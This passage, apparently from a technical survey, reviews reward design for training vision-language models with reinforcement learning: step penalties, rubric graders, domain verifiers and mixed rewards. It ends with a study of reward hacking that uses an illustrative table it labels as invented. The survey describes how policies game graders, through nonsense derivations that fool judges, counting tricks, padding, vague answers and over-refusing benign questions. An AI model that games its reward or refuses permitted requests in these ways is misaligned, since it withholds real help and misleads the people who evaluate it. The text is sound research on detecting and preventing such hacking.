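|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 60.7 | 80.1 | 83.3 | 62.3 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
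| BLINK | 46.9 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 48.6 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| RealWorldQA | 63.4 | 62.1 | 64.9 | 60.6 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| MathVision | 21.4 | 23.4 | 26.3 | 27.0 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| ChartQA | 83.1 | 83.3 | 86.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.4 |

Most of the improvement on V\* came from rewarding answers. Perceval added 3.2 points for the 3B model and 2.1 for the 7B model, or about six and four questions out of 191. The models also improved on MathVision, even though Perceval never scored a mathematics problem in training. Min and colleagues think that better perception carried over to problems that depend on reading a figure. The ChartQA results are less clear, because the 7B model lost 0.7 points and the paper gives the 3B model's score as 86.48 in one place and 85.04 in another.

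Raising the penalty strength $\alpha$ to 0.3 lowered the 3B model's score on V\* to 78.5, below the 80.1 of ordinary GRPO. Min and colleagues attribute the drop to penalizing harmless words in each marked passage, such as articles and prepositions, as much as the false ones. They compared values of $\alpha$ on the same benchmarks used for the main results, so the gains at 0.1 are probably somewhat overstated.

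Perceval can also correct a response after training. The program cuts the response just before the first marked passage, the policy continues from there, and Perceval checks again. With up to 16 attempts, this raised the 3B policy's score on V\* to 89.5, compared with 85.9 for a majority vote among 16 responses. The score was slightly lower, at 88.5, when the policy received an explanation of its error before continuing.

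To test for reward hacking, Min and colleagues tracked the share of responses in which Perceval found a hallucination. The share fell and then levelled off, which they take as a sign that the policy wasn't learning to deceive Perceval, since deception would have kept pushing the share down. This is weak evidence, because real improvement could also keep pushing the share down, and a policy could swap errors that Perceval catches for errors it misses while the share stays level. An oracle judge would have to check the same responses to tell these cases apart.

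### Comparing each response with a reference

In *PaLMR*, Li, Hui and colleagues (2026) also reward faithful reasoning, but with a single verdict on the whole chain of thought. They first tried having a language model extract each visual claim from a response and check it against a list of facts. This judge was reliable when the reasoning was mostly right, but much less so when it was partly wrong, which is when reliability matters most for a reward.

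They switched from scoring claims one response at a time to comparing responses. Gemini writes a detailed description of each training image, and repeated comparisons among sampled responses select a good one as the reference. During training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a text-only language model, uses the description to judge whether the policy's new response is more faithful than the reference. On 100 responses to geometry problems, these verdicts agreed with people more than 88% of the time, well above the rate for the earlier method.

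The verdict acts as a gate:

$$R = S_{\text{vis}}\,\big(0.9\,S_{\text{ans}} + 0.1\,S_{\text{fmt}}\big)$$

where $S_{\text{vis}}$ is 1 if the new response wins and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms score the answer and the format. If the judge catches the misread axis, response B gets 0 even though its answer is right. PaLMR can thus discourage B outright, which Perceval's formula can't do, but the negative advantage falls on B's correct subtraction too.

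The gate also measures whether a response beats a reference, which is slightly different from whether it is faithful. A response with one visual error can beat a reference with two, while an accurate response may not beat an equally accurate reference. The judge can check only what Gemini's description mentions.

Training with PaLMR on 4,728 examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score on MMMU, a set of exam-style questions with images, from 64.3 to 66.8, while ordinary GRPO gave 64.0. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, PaLMR scored slightly below GRPO, with 75.2 against 75.3 on HallusionBench, a hallucination test, and 60.0 against 60.8 on the part of MathVerse that puts the whole problem in the image. Li and colleagues attribute this to the references, which came from the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A stronger policy beats them nearly every time, so the gate stays open and the method works like ordinary GRPO.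 Anyone using such references would need to replace them as the policy improves.

Two softer versions, one that added the visual score to the reward and one that gave it as a bonus, reached slightly higher peak accuracy on MathVerse. But their accuracy fluctuated widely during training, while the gated version's rose steadily. Some of PaLMR's persistent failures in training came from its answer check, which required an exact match and so rejected "blue" when the label was "cyan".

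### Writing criteria for each question

A rubric lists what a good response to one question should contain. Its author can study the image before training and write down facts for a judge to look for in the response text. *V-Rubrics* (2026) provides rubrics for 50,248 training examples from 17 datasets of charts, documents, diagrams, mathematics and photographs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the 352,938 criteria, about seven per example, from the image, the question and a reference response. Each criterion concerns visual faithfulness, consistent reasoning or following the instruction, and is weighted by importance.

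During training, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B marks each criterion as met or not. It receives the response and the criterion, but not the image. If $s_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and $\rho_j$ is that criterion's share of the total weight, the reward is

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{ans}} + (1-\alpha)\sum_j \rho_j s_j$$

Some criteria describe a likely mistake, such as reading a stacked bar as a single total. A response that makes one of these mistakes loses its credit for both the answer and the rubric.

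The chart question might have three criteria: the response says that May's sales were 40 (weight 2), it says that June's were 55 (weight 2), and it subtracts its two figures correctly (weight 1). Their shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With the answer and the rubric counting equally, the four responses score as follows:

| Response | May is 40 | June is 55 | Correct subtraction | Rubric score | Reward | Advantage | Advantage for the answer alone |
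|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +1.59 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.09 | +1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.65 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −1.03 | −1 |

The rubric separates A from B, which scoring the answer alone couldn't do. B's advantage drops almost to zero, and C, which read the chart correctly, is penalized less than D.

The full method gives different parts of a response different advantages. It standardises each criterion's scores separately within the group, as GRPO does with rewards. The judge also quotes the sentence that decided each criterion, and the credit for that criterion goes to every token up to the end of the quoted sentence. If B writes one sentence about May, one about June and one with the subtraction, those sentences get advantages of about +0.01, +0.21 and +0.56, so the policy learns mostly from the part that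 B got right.

Because credit goes to everything before the quoted sentence, the penalty for C's bad subtraction, which comes last, also falls on the two correct readings before it. The sentences in C get about −0.36, −0.56 and −0.67. The correct readings get a smaller penalty than they would if only the answer were scored, but training still discourages them.

*V-Rubrics* tests the method on Qwen3-VL-8B after a round of supervised training. The general average covers MMBench and three versions of MMMU, and the other average covers seven tests of mathematics, charts and logic.

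| Model | General average | Mathematics, charts and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, as released | 67.6 | 58.6 |
| After supervised training | 64.9 | 58.5 |
| Then GRPO on answers | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Then GRPO on answers and rubrics | 68.0 | 62.5 |

On the general tests, the supervised training lowered the score by 2.7 points, so the final model is only 0.4 points better than the one Alibaba released. GRPO on answers is a fairer comparison because it used the same examples and starting point, though a different batch size. Compared with it, rubrics added 1.8 points on the general tests and 0.5 on the others. They helped on MathVision (58.9 against 56.7) but not on the vision-only part of MathVerse (49.4 against 52.2). They also did not help on CharXiv, a test of reasoning about scientific charts (56.6 against 57.0), which is a little disappointing for a method built for visual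 evidence.

Most of the gain came from adding the rubric score to the reward, which brought the general average to 67.7 with a single advantage for the whole response. Scoring the criteria separately and assigning credit to individual sentences added only 0.3 points.

### Checking criteria with code

A judge that reads the criteria can still be fooled by the response. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, reduce this risk by letting code make the decision wherever possible. Their method, RLR³, handles two types of criteria differently:

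1. If a criterion has a definite value, such as a number, a date, a list or a box, a language model copies the value that the response states. Code then compares it with the stored target.
2. If a criterion needs interpretation, the same language model judges it against a written reference and gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

About 61% of the criteria in this model's training data are of the first type. The model that writes the rubrics is not allowed to present a judgement as a value that code can check. For example, the criterion "the man in the red hat stands left of the bicycle", with a target of "true", would appear to use code but leave the whole decision to the language model.

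RLR³ also limits the language model's input. When the model copies a value from the response, it doesn't receive the target, because it might report that instead. It never receives the image, because it might work out the answer itself and attribute it to the response.

The reward is the weighted sum of the criterion scores, but it drops to zero if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or below full marks on two of them. For the chart question, the final answer would be essential and the two readings additional. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, A gets full marks, B gets 60%, and C and D get nothing, which gives advantages of about +1.41, +0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. RLR³ therefore ignores C's correct readings, which *V-Rubrics* credits, but it prevents a policy from making up for wrong answers with points for easy observations.

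Before applying this rule, RLR³ stretches the scores within each group so that small differences count. If four transcriptions of a document score between 0.90 and 0.99, the worst becomes 0.5 and the best 1. The rule for essential criteria can then give no reward even to a response that scored 0.90 on two of them, because stretching lowers both scores to 0.5 when others in the group score 0.99.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B with three public training sets and averaged the results over 15 benchmarks. The untrained model scored 73.5.

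| Training set | GRPO on answers | RLR³ |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The best result is 4.7 points above the untrained model, but GRPO on answers gained 3.9 points from the same data, so the rubrics account for 0.8. The advantage was larger on the other two datasets, at 1.3 and 1.7 points. For both methods, Yu and colleagues saved the model every 100 steps and reported the version with the best average on these same 15 benchmarks, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic. The gap between the methods varied widely across benchmarks. With DeepVision, RLR³ was 5.7 points ahead on MathVerse but 3.6 behind on DynaMath, another mathematics test.

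### An audit with responses that deserve no credit

The language model that applies the rubrics also needed training. Before training, it judged 71.7% of criteria correctly. Reinforcement learning on labels that several stronger models agreed on raised this to 95.0%, though the trained model judged every criterion correctly for only 87.3% of responses.

Yu and colleagues then wrote 1,000 abnormal responses and measured how often each version of the judge gave them undeserved credit. Of these responses, 250 discussed the problem without giving a final answer, 250 were off topic, 250 were plausible but wrong, and 250 were written to exploit weaknesses that an earlier search had found.

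| Version of the judge | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Off topic | Plausible but wrong | Written to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR³ | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Also sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Also sees the targets | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Decides without code | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The version without code scores highest on ordinary responses but does worse on every kind of abnormal response, so choosing by accuracy on ordinary responses would have been a mistake. The differences are only a few points, and the smallest may be noise, but they matter because reinforcement learning pushes policies toward responses that are wrongly rewarded.

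In one case, the question was which book in a price list was the cheapest. The response put the prices into meaningless integrals and claimed that the derivation had confirmed the answer, but it never named a book. A judge alone gave it full credit. With RLR³, the language model found no title to copy, so the code returned 0. Even so, RLR³ gave undeserved credit for 18% of the criteria in responses written to exploit it, so a policy could still find many such errors.

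None of the audit's four types covers responses with the right answer and an invented visual detail, which is where seeing the image would help a judge most. RLR³ catches B's misreadings because the rubric contains the true sales figures. If B also claimed that sales fell in July, and no criterion mentioned July, the false claim would not lower B's score. Perceval could mark it, but only if it read the chart correctly.

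### Ways to earn step scores without better reasoning

The rule for combining step scores can itself favor longer or shorter responses. If the reward is the sum of the scores, ten mediocre steps worth 0.8 each beat four good ones worth 0.95 each, by 8 to 3.8. If it is the product, the shorter response wins by 0.81 to 0.11, and the policy learns to skip steps. Averaging can also reward padding. A response with three steps at 0.9 and one misreading at 0.2 averages 0.73, and adding six restatements of the question at 0.95 each would raise that to 0.86.

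Li and colleagues found that all three visual rewards they compared made responses longer than ordinary GRPO did. They attribute this to the policy describing the image before reasoning about it. They may be right, but length alone doesn't show whether the extra text is useful description or padding.

A policy can also avoid penalties by saying less. "Sales rose over the period" contains nothing for Perceval to mark, while "May's bar stands at 40" is penalized if it is wrong. Perceval's penalty gives no credit for correct claims, so only the reward for the answer encourages the policy to be specific. Rubrics handle this better because they can include a criterion that the response must state May's sales. Criteria about mistakes to avoid don't help, since a vague response passes them all.

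Two methods from 2025 limit the harm from unreliable reasoning scores by tying them to the answer. In SophiaVL-R1, by Kaixuan Fan and others, a model gives each chain of thought a single score. For each question, training compares the average reasoning score of responses with right answers to that of responses with wrong ones. If the wrong ones score higher, the method gives the reasoning scores less weight. It also phases out the reasoning score during training, so the final stage depends mostly on the answers.

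This check assumes that responses with right answers also have better reasoning. That is often true, but not in the cases that step scores are meant to correct. If an accurate judge gives chart responses A to D scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, then A and B, which have the right answer, average 0.6, while C and D average 0.7. The method would then discount the judge's scores even though they are correct.

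Ruilin Luo and others introduced URSA, a training method for visual mathematics that uses step scores only to reduce the reward for a right answer. A wrong answer gets 0, so padding and polished wording can't raise its reward. A right answer gets the full reward unless the process reward model's score falls sharply from one step to the next, in which case it gets less. Because the penalty depends on a relative fall, it doesn't matter much whether the judge is generally generous or harsh. But an error in the first step may cause no fall. If the judge gives B's first misreading a low score and the later steps equally low ones, B keeps its full reward.

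## Combining rewards across tasks

Most training runs use several rewards. For a single question, developers often add weighted terms, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. They also switch rewards when the task changes. The weights are meant to reflect how much each term matters, but GRPO can cancel their effect.

### How a small term can control the update

Suppose the policy answers a hard question eight times. All eight answers are wrong, but seven are in the right format. If the format term has weight $w$, those seven responses get a reward of $w$ and the eighth gets 0. The mean is $\tfrac{7}{8}w$ and the standard deviation is $w\sqrt{\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{1}{8}} \approx 0.331w$, so the advantages are

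$$\frac{w-\tfrac{7}{8}w}{0.331w} \approx +0.38 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0-\tfrac{7}{8}w}{0.331w} \approx -2.65$$

The format weight cancels out, so a weight of 0.1 gives exactly the same advantages as the 0.5 used in *MM-Eureka* (2025), an early project that trained VLMs with rule-based rewards.

The weight matters again once the answers differ. If one of the seven well-formatted responses is correct, the badly formatted one gets an advantage of −0.63 with a weight of 0.1 and −1.44 with a weight of 0.5.

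The same thing happens when every answer is right, which becomes more common as the policy improves. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), from the GLM-V Team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a pilot run in which over half the prompts had accuracy above 90% after 200 steps. At 90% accuracy, eight independent responses would all be right 43% of the time, and in those cases the smaller reward terms would determine the update.

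Those terms may be trivial. GRIT's reward includes 0.1 for wording that resembles the reference answer, so when all the other reward terms tie, the policy gets a full-sized update towards the reference's phrasing. The combined reward that Zhang and colleagues tested with BaseReward has a similar problem when every answer is wrong, because only the learned scores differ and training reinforces the wrong answers that BaseReward scores highest.

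Many developers discard groups in which all the rewards are equal, but that filter would keep the group in the example because its format rewards differ. To remove the group, the filter would have to be applied only to the answer reward. Another option is to skip the division by the standard deviation, which leaves advantages of +0.0125 and −0.0875 when $w = 0.1$. A third is to normalise each term separately and then apply the weights, as *V-Rubrics* does with its criteria. This gives +0.04 and −0.26, so the format still has a small effect.

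### Visual and textual steps on the same scale

Shared normalisation can also distort a single reward when it covers different kinds of reasoning step. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PDCR*, found this problem in a reward that measures how much each step raises the policy's confidence in the known answer $y^{*}$:

$$g_k = \log \pi(y^{*} \mid v,q,h_{\le k}) - \log \pi(y^{*} \mid v,q,h_{<k})$$

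Here $v$ is the image, $q$ the question and $h_{\le k}$ the reasoning through step $k$. If reading a bar in a chart raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20%, the gain is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. PACR, the earlier text-only method behind this reward, computes each step's return by adding discounted gains from later steps. It then rescales the returns of all steps in the group so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

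In a sample that Yoon and colleagues annotated, only 31.4% of steps described the image, and the rest reasoned from text. The highest and lowest returns therefore tend to come from textual steps. Suppose three visual steps have returns of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, while the textual steps range from −1 to 3. If all the returns are rescaled together to run from 0 to 1, the visual steps get 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, so training barely distinguishes the best from the worst. If the visual steps are rescaled separately, they get 0, 0.5 and 1.

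PDCR (Perception-Decomposed Confidence Reward) gives each kind of step its own scale. To tell the kinds apart, it compares a step's log-probability given the real image with its log-probability given a blank white one. Otsu's method, a standard clustering rule, then splits the steps into two groups. The split matched the annotated labels 76.2% of the time, a modest result given that labeling every step textual would have matched 68.6%.

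The scores below are averages over seven benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL.

| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 41.4 |
| GRPO on answers | 43.6 | 51.5 |
| GRPO, resampling until right and wrong answers are mixed | 44.1 | 52.0 |
| Answers and confidence gains, one scale (PACR) | 44.4 | 52.2 |
| Two scales, steps split at random | 44.1 | 52.3 |
| Two scales, steps split by use of the image (PDCR) | 45.2 | 52.9 |

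Using separate scales raised PACR's scores by 0.8 and 0.7 points, while a random split made almost no difference. This supports the diagnosis, though the gains are small. PACR uses about 1.5 times as much compute per training step as GRPO, and PDCR needs one more pass through the model for each response.

Using separate scales can also magnify noise, much as dividing by the standard deviation does in GRPO. For example, visual returns of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 would become 0, 0.5 and 1. PDCR can learn from groups in which every answer is wrong, which Yoon and colleagues count as an advantage. But rescaled returns are never negative in their equations, so the update reinforces nearly every step of the wrong responses in such a group. The reward also measures whether a step makes the right answer more likely, so a step that misreads the image can still earn a reward.

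### A verifier for each domain

The GLM-V Team trained GLM-4.1V-Thinking (9 billion parameters) and GLM-4.5V (106 billion) with reinforcement learning on tasks covering science, charts, documents, text recognition, grounding, video and computer screens. Each domain has its own verifier because the same response can be right in one and wrong in another.

For example, the mathematics verifier compares numbers within a tolerance, so it treats "43" and "43.0" as equal. In text recognition, the extra characters are a mistake. That verifier uses edit distance $d$, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other:

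$$r = 1 - \frac{d}{\max(|\text{answer}|,\ |\text{reference}|)}$$

The reward for matching "43.0" against "43" is 0.5, because turning the first into the second takes two deletions and the longer string has four characters. Chart questions allow a tolerance for most numbers but not for years, presumably because 2019 is within 0.1% of 2020. A language model judges physics answers that include units.

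Edit distance weights every character equally. If a receipt shows a total of 1000.00 and the policy outputs 100.00, it still gets a reward of 0.86 because only one character is missing.

A verifier has to find the final answer in a response before checking it. Language models extracted answers well for simple questions but often failed when the answers were varied, repetitive or very long. The GLM-V Team therefore trained the policy to put its final answer between two special markers, and the verifier checks only the text between them. When a chain of thought runs too long, the team inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, which prompts the policy to answer. Simply cutting off the response would normally result in a reward of 0, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point.

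Other checks cover format and style. On open-ended tasks, a response gets a minimal reward if its answer contains the special markers. Responses that heavily mix Chinese and English or repeat large blocks of text also get a low reward. A separate reward model scores fluency and how well the answer follows the instructions.

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* recommends unit tests for the reward code in each domain. A unit test runs the code on a fixed example and compares the result with the expected reward. The examples should resemble the responses that the policy actually writes. A first set might include these:

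| Domain | Reference | Response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43 | 43.0 | 1 |
| Mathematics | 43 | a single opening bracket | 0 |
| Text recognition | 43 | 43.0 | 0.5 |
| Chart, year | 2020 | 2019 | 0 |
| Counting | 3 | a trio of mugs | 1 |
| Counting | 3 | a correct number between 0 and 10 | 0 |

After more than 500 iterations of a pilot run, the policy gave the last response to a counting problem, and a language-model judge wrongly gave it a high reward. The policy's answer to a physics question about relativity, "a velocity very close to the speed of light", also earned a high reward.

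### When one domain has a weak verifier

A bad verifier can damage skills it never scores. In one run, the GLM-V Team combined a carefully tuned verifier for science and mathematics with two weaker ones for other questions. The policy adjusted its outputs on single-image questions to raise the reward without becoming more accurate, and on multi-image questions it learned shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the verifier.

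After step 150, the science reward stopped growing and the overall benchmark score declined. Scores on MMMU, MathVista and the scientific diagram test AI2D dropped sharply, even though the science verifier was sound.

The GLM-V Team concludes that a weak verifier in any domain can collapse the whole run. The example makes this plausible, since all the domains update the same model and GRPO reinforces a response as strongly for an undeserved reward as for an earned one. But the run had two weak verifiers, so it can't show how much damage either would have done alone. This failure showed up after 150 steps, while the counting trick took more than 500, which is another reason not to rely on a short trial.

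The team also warns that mixing format and correctness rewards may destabilise training if format errors are frequent, and recommends teaching the format fully in supervised training first. The weight cancellation may be one reason for the instability, because every format error in a group with tied answers causes a large update.

With good verifiers, training on one domain often helped others. The GLM-V Team trained GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking separately on science, on charts and text recognition, on grounding, and on operating graphical user interfaces (GUIs), and also on all four together. For example, training on science improved grounding, and training on GUIs improved every area tested. Training on all four beat every single-domain run on science, charts and text recognition, and general image questions, but not on grounding or GUIs.

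This comparison favours the mixed run, which used as many examples from each domain as the corresponding single-domain run and so far more data in total. The extra training may explain some of its advantage, and it makes the lack of improvement on grounding more striking.

### Mixing rules with preferences

Xiaomi trained MiMo-VL-7B on verifiable rewards and human-style preferences in the same run. The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2025) describes a router that picks one reward for each question according to its task. A rule checks answers to mathematics questions. Answers about when something happens in a video are scored by how much the predicted time span overlaps the true one. Boxes are scored by GIoU, a version of IoU that also penalises distance between boxes that don't overlap. The text or image reward model scores answers to open-ended questions. To limit reward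 hacking, Xiaomi trained the reward models and the policy on the same questions, so that the reward models would at least be familiar with the questions.

Xiaomi rescales every reward to between 0 and 1 and adds no format reward. If the rescaling is linear, it doesn't affect GRPO, because each question uses only one reward and GRPO normalizes rewards within each group. The balance between tasks then depends on how many questions each task contributes and how often the rewards within a group differ.

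Reinforcement learning raised MiMo-VL's scores from 85.7 to 89.6 on RefCOCO and from 57.9 to 60.4 on MathVision. Xiaomi says performance improved on nearly all tasks, but the score on Video-MMMU, a test of learning from educational videos, fell from 53.1 to 43.3.

Xiaomi also found it difficult for joint training to match the results of training on each task separately. It suspects response length is partly responsible, because reasoning tasks encouraged longer chains of thought while grounding and counting encouraged shorter ones. Differences in task difficulty and reward hacking are other possible causes, but the team had not determined which were responsible.

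Qwen3-VL's training separates the rewards more by stage. Its reasoning stage uses only rule-checked tasks, and its general stage adds judge models. By contrast, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers Alibaba's text-only models, lists a third source of reward, a model trained on human preferences that scores responses without a reference answer.

In the reasoning stage, the Qwen Team fixed the proportion of each task in every batch, based on preliminary experiments. It used task-specific prompts instead of rewards to get the right format, and penalised responses in a different language from the prompt. Faults such as repetition and language mixing are rare in ordinary training, so for the general stage the team collected prompts known to provoke them, which lets the penalties apply often enough for the model to learn from them.

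The reinforcement learning account in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* doesn't mention interference between tasks. It also doesn't compare mixed and separate training, so it doesn't show that the two-stage design avoids interference.

Weights can also cause trouble within a single task. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (SeerRay Team, 2026) describes a 0.8-billion-parameter model that transcribes documents and answers questions about them. For a full page, the model's reward combines scores for text, tables and formulas, each weighted by its share of the characters in the correct transcription. Suppose a page is 90% text, 7.5% table and 2.5% formula, and two responses transcribe the table perfectly. One scores 0.98 on the text but 0 on the formula, for a reward of 0.957. The other scores 0.95 on the text and gets the formula right, for a reward of 0.955. The first response gets a slightly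 higher reward even though it fails on the formula and the second makes only a few more mistakes in the text.

An output scores 0 if the program can't parse it or if it breaks the required format or length limit. This avoids a separate format bonus, so a group of wrong answers that all score 0 produces no update.

The SeerRay Team also found that introducing question-answering data about documents too early interfered with learning to transcribe them, but the same data helped once transcription was strong. As an alternative to mixed rewards, the team tried distillation from several teachers, each specialised in one task. The student learns to match each teacher's token probabilities on responses the student writes. This gave competitive transcription with less compute, but a longer run with mixed rewards did better on both tasks.

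### An order of work

1. Teach the output format with supervised examples until errors are rare. Then give unreadable responses 0 instead of paying a bonus for readable ones.
2. Write a verifier for each domain, with unit tests drawn from the policy's own responses. Add a test for every exploit that turns up.
3. Train briefly on each domain alone. Drop data that brings no improvement, and keep the scores as a baseline.
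4. Sample some groups and compute their advantages with each reward term removed in turn. If a minor term controls many of them, normalise the terms separately or filter groups by the answer reward alone.
5. Combine the domains and set their balance through the number of questions. Compare each domain's reward with an independent test score, and pause the whole run if the two diverge.
6. Compare the mixed model with the baselines from step 3. If a domain has fallen behind, give it a separate training stage or distil it from a specialist.

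## Detecting reward hacking during training

A reward can rise because the policy is getting better at its task or because it has found a flaw in the reward. Telling these apart requires grading the same responses in another way. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, probably the most direct controlled study of reward hacking in VLMs. They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, on rewards with known flaws, and used the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B as the oracle judge to grade the responses separately.

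Most of the experiments used safety questions about images. A benign question might ask what is on a kitchen counter, while a risky one might ask for help making a weapon shown in the picture. The policy should answer benign questions and refuse risky ones. Another Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-397B, labeled the questions and wrote reference responses. Each policy went through supervised fine-tuning on 2,439 examples and then GRPO on 649 questions, 234 of them risky. The test set had 320 questions.

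### A reward that favours refusing

The simplest reward, R1, scores only the decision to answer or refuse. A program counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "unable to". R2 changes these scores, halves them, and adds a score for matching the reference response.

| Question | R1: refuse | R1: answer | R2: refuse | R2: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 | +2 | −2.5 |
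| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Under R1, refusing instead of answering gains 6 points on a risky question and loses 3 on a benign one. If the policy thinks a question has a probability $p$ of being risky, the expected gain from refusing is

$$6p - 3(1-p) = 9p - 3$$

This is positive once $p$ exceeds one third, so the policy should refuse many questions that are probably harmless. In the training set, 36% of the questions were risky, so refusing every question would average +0.12 and answering every question would average −0.12.

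Yao and colleagues blame this imbalance for the excessive refusals, but GRPO should remove much of it, because all the responses in a group answer the same question and so have the same label. Suppose two of eight responses are refusals. On a risky question, the refusals get an advantage of +1.73 and the answers get −0.58. On a benign question, the signs are reversed but the sizes are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference between 6 points and 3. A policy that couldn't tell the questions apart would then move towards refusing only if more than half of them were risky.

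The length penalty is less conspicuous but may matter more. All the rewards for safety questions subtract 0.01 per word, add 0.1 if the response has more than five words, and subtract 0.3 for heavy repetition. If all eight responses answer a benign question, their R1 scores differ mainly because of length. Suppose four have 20 words and four have 60. The rewards are 1.4 and 1.0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 and −1. R1 does not score the answer's content, so the highest-scoring response to a benign question is any six-word answer, such as "There are some things in here." It gets 1.54, while a careful 60-word description gets 1.0.

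The phrase matching could also award the 3 points for refusing a risky question to a response that opens with "I'm sorry" but then gives the dangerous instructions.

### Four measures

Yao and colleagues use two kinds of oracle judgement. In one, the judge sees a single response with the image, the question, its risk label and the reference, and decides whether the response is hacking. In the other, it scores the responses from before and after reinforcement learning from 0 to 10. They calculate four measures from these judgements:

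- Reward Hacking Rate (RHR) is the share of the trained policy's responses that the oracle labels as hacking.
- Newly Rewarded Failure Rate (NRFR) is the same share, counted only where the trained policy's response gets a higher training reward than the starting model's response.
- Reward-Oracle Gap (ROG) is the average change in the oracle's score. A negative value means that quality fell.
- Worse Rate (WR) is the share of responses that score lower than the starting model's.

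The eight results below are invented. The rewards follow R1, including its length terms.

| Question | What the trained policy does | Reward, before → after | Hacking? | Oracle score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign 1 | Gives a vague, short answer | 1.0 → 1.5 | Yes | 8 → 3 |
| Benign 2 | Gives a vague, short answer | 1.0 → 1.5 | Yes | 7 → 3 |
| Benign 3 | Refuses | 1.0 → −1.5 | Yes | 8 → 1 |
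| Benign 4 | Answers well in fewer words | 1.0 → 1.3 | No | 7 → 8 |
| Benign 5 | Answers slightly less well | 1.0 → 1.0 | No | 7 → 6 |
| Benign 6 | Answers at greater length | 1.0 → 0.8 | No | 7 → 6 |
| Risky 1 | Refuses, having helped before | −3.5 → 3.0 | No | 2 → 9 |
| Risky 2 | Refuses, as before | 2.9 → 2.9 | No | 9 → 9 |

The average reward rises from 0.68 to 1.31. The oracle labels three of the eight responses as hacking, so RHR is 37.5%. The reward rose in four cases, and two of those are hacking, so NRFR is 50%. The changes in the oracle's score add up to −10, which makes ROG −1.25. Five responses scored lower than before, so WR is 62.5%.

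NRFR is higher than RHR here, which means failures are more common where the reward rose than overall. Yao and colleagues found this pattern in several settings, including the 2B and 32B models under both R1 and R2. They conclude that reinforcement learning was creating failures, not just leaving old ones in place.

NRFR alone can't prove this, because it doesn't account for whether the starting model's response was already a failure. Suppose the starting model refused a benign question in 30 words and the trained one refuses it in 10. The reward rises by 0.2 and the case counts towards NRFR, although training didn't create the failure. A more direct measure would count the questions on which the oracle accepts the old response and rejects the new one.

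NRFR also misses new refusals of benign questions, the failure that R1 was designed to provoke. Such a refusal loses 3 points, so it can raise the reward only if the old answer was at least 300 words longer. In the invented table, the refusal of Benign 3 therefore adds to RHR but not to NRFR. The high NRFR under R1 must come mostly from other behaviour, such as vague answers or stock refusals of risky questions that the judge found unhelpful. This is more consistent with the incentive to write less than with the incentive to refuse.

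### Larger models and better rewards

The next table gives the results on clearly benign and clearly risky questions. R3 adds a check on visual evidence to R2.

| Model size | RHR with R1 | RHR with R2 | RHR with R3 | ROG with R2 | WR with R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
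| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward. With R1, nearly all of the improvement came between 2B and 8B. The further drop to 18.3% at 32B is a difference of two or three questions.

The 32B model still did badly under R1. Its responses scored 0.64 points lower on average than before reinforcement learning, and 54.9% of them were worse. Since the judge labeled only 18.3% as hacking, at least a third of its responses got worse without being labeled as hacks. Shorter, less detailed answers would produce this result.

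Some of the 54.9% may be noise, because WR counts even small drops in score. Comparing two responses from the starting model would show how often the judge scores one lower by chance. The judge's prompt also identifies which response came from the trained model and always places it second. Hiding the labels and shuffling the order would make the comparison fairer.

R2 cut hacking sharply at 2B and 4B and less at larger sizes. Its scores for the decision can't explain this, since by themselves they favour refusing once the risk exceeds 36%, barely higher than R1's one third. The improvement more likely comes from the added score for matching the reference, which is

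$$k = 3\sqrt{c}$$

where $c$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. An answer that contains a quarter of them gets 1.5 points, while a refusal or an empty remark gets almost nothing. Word matching is still a crude check. "The mug is left of the kettle" and "the kettle is left of the mug" get the same score.

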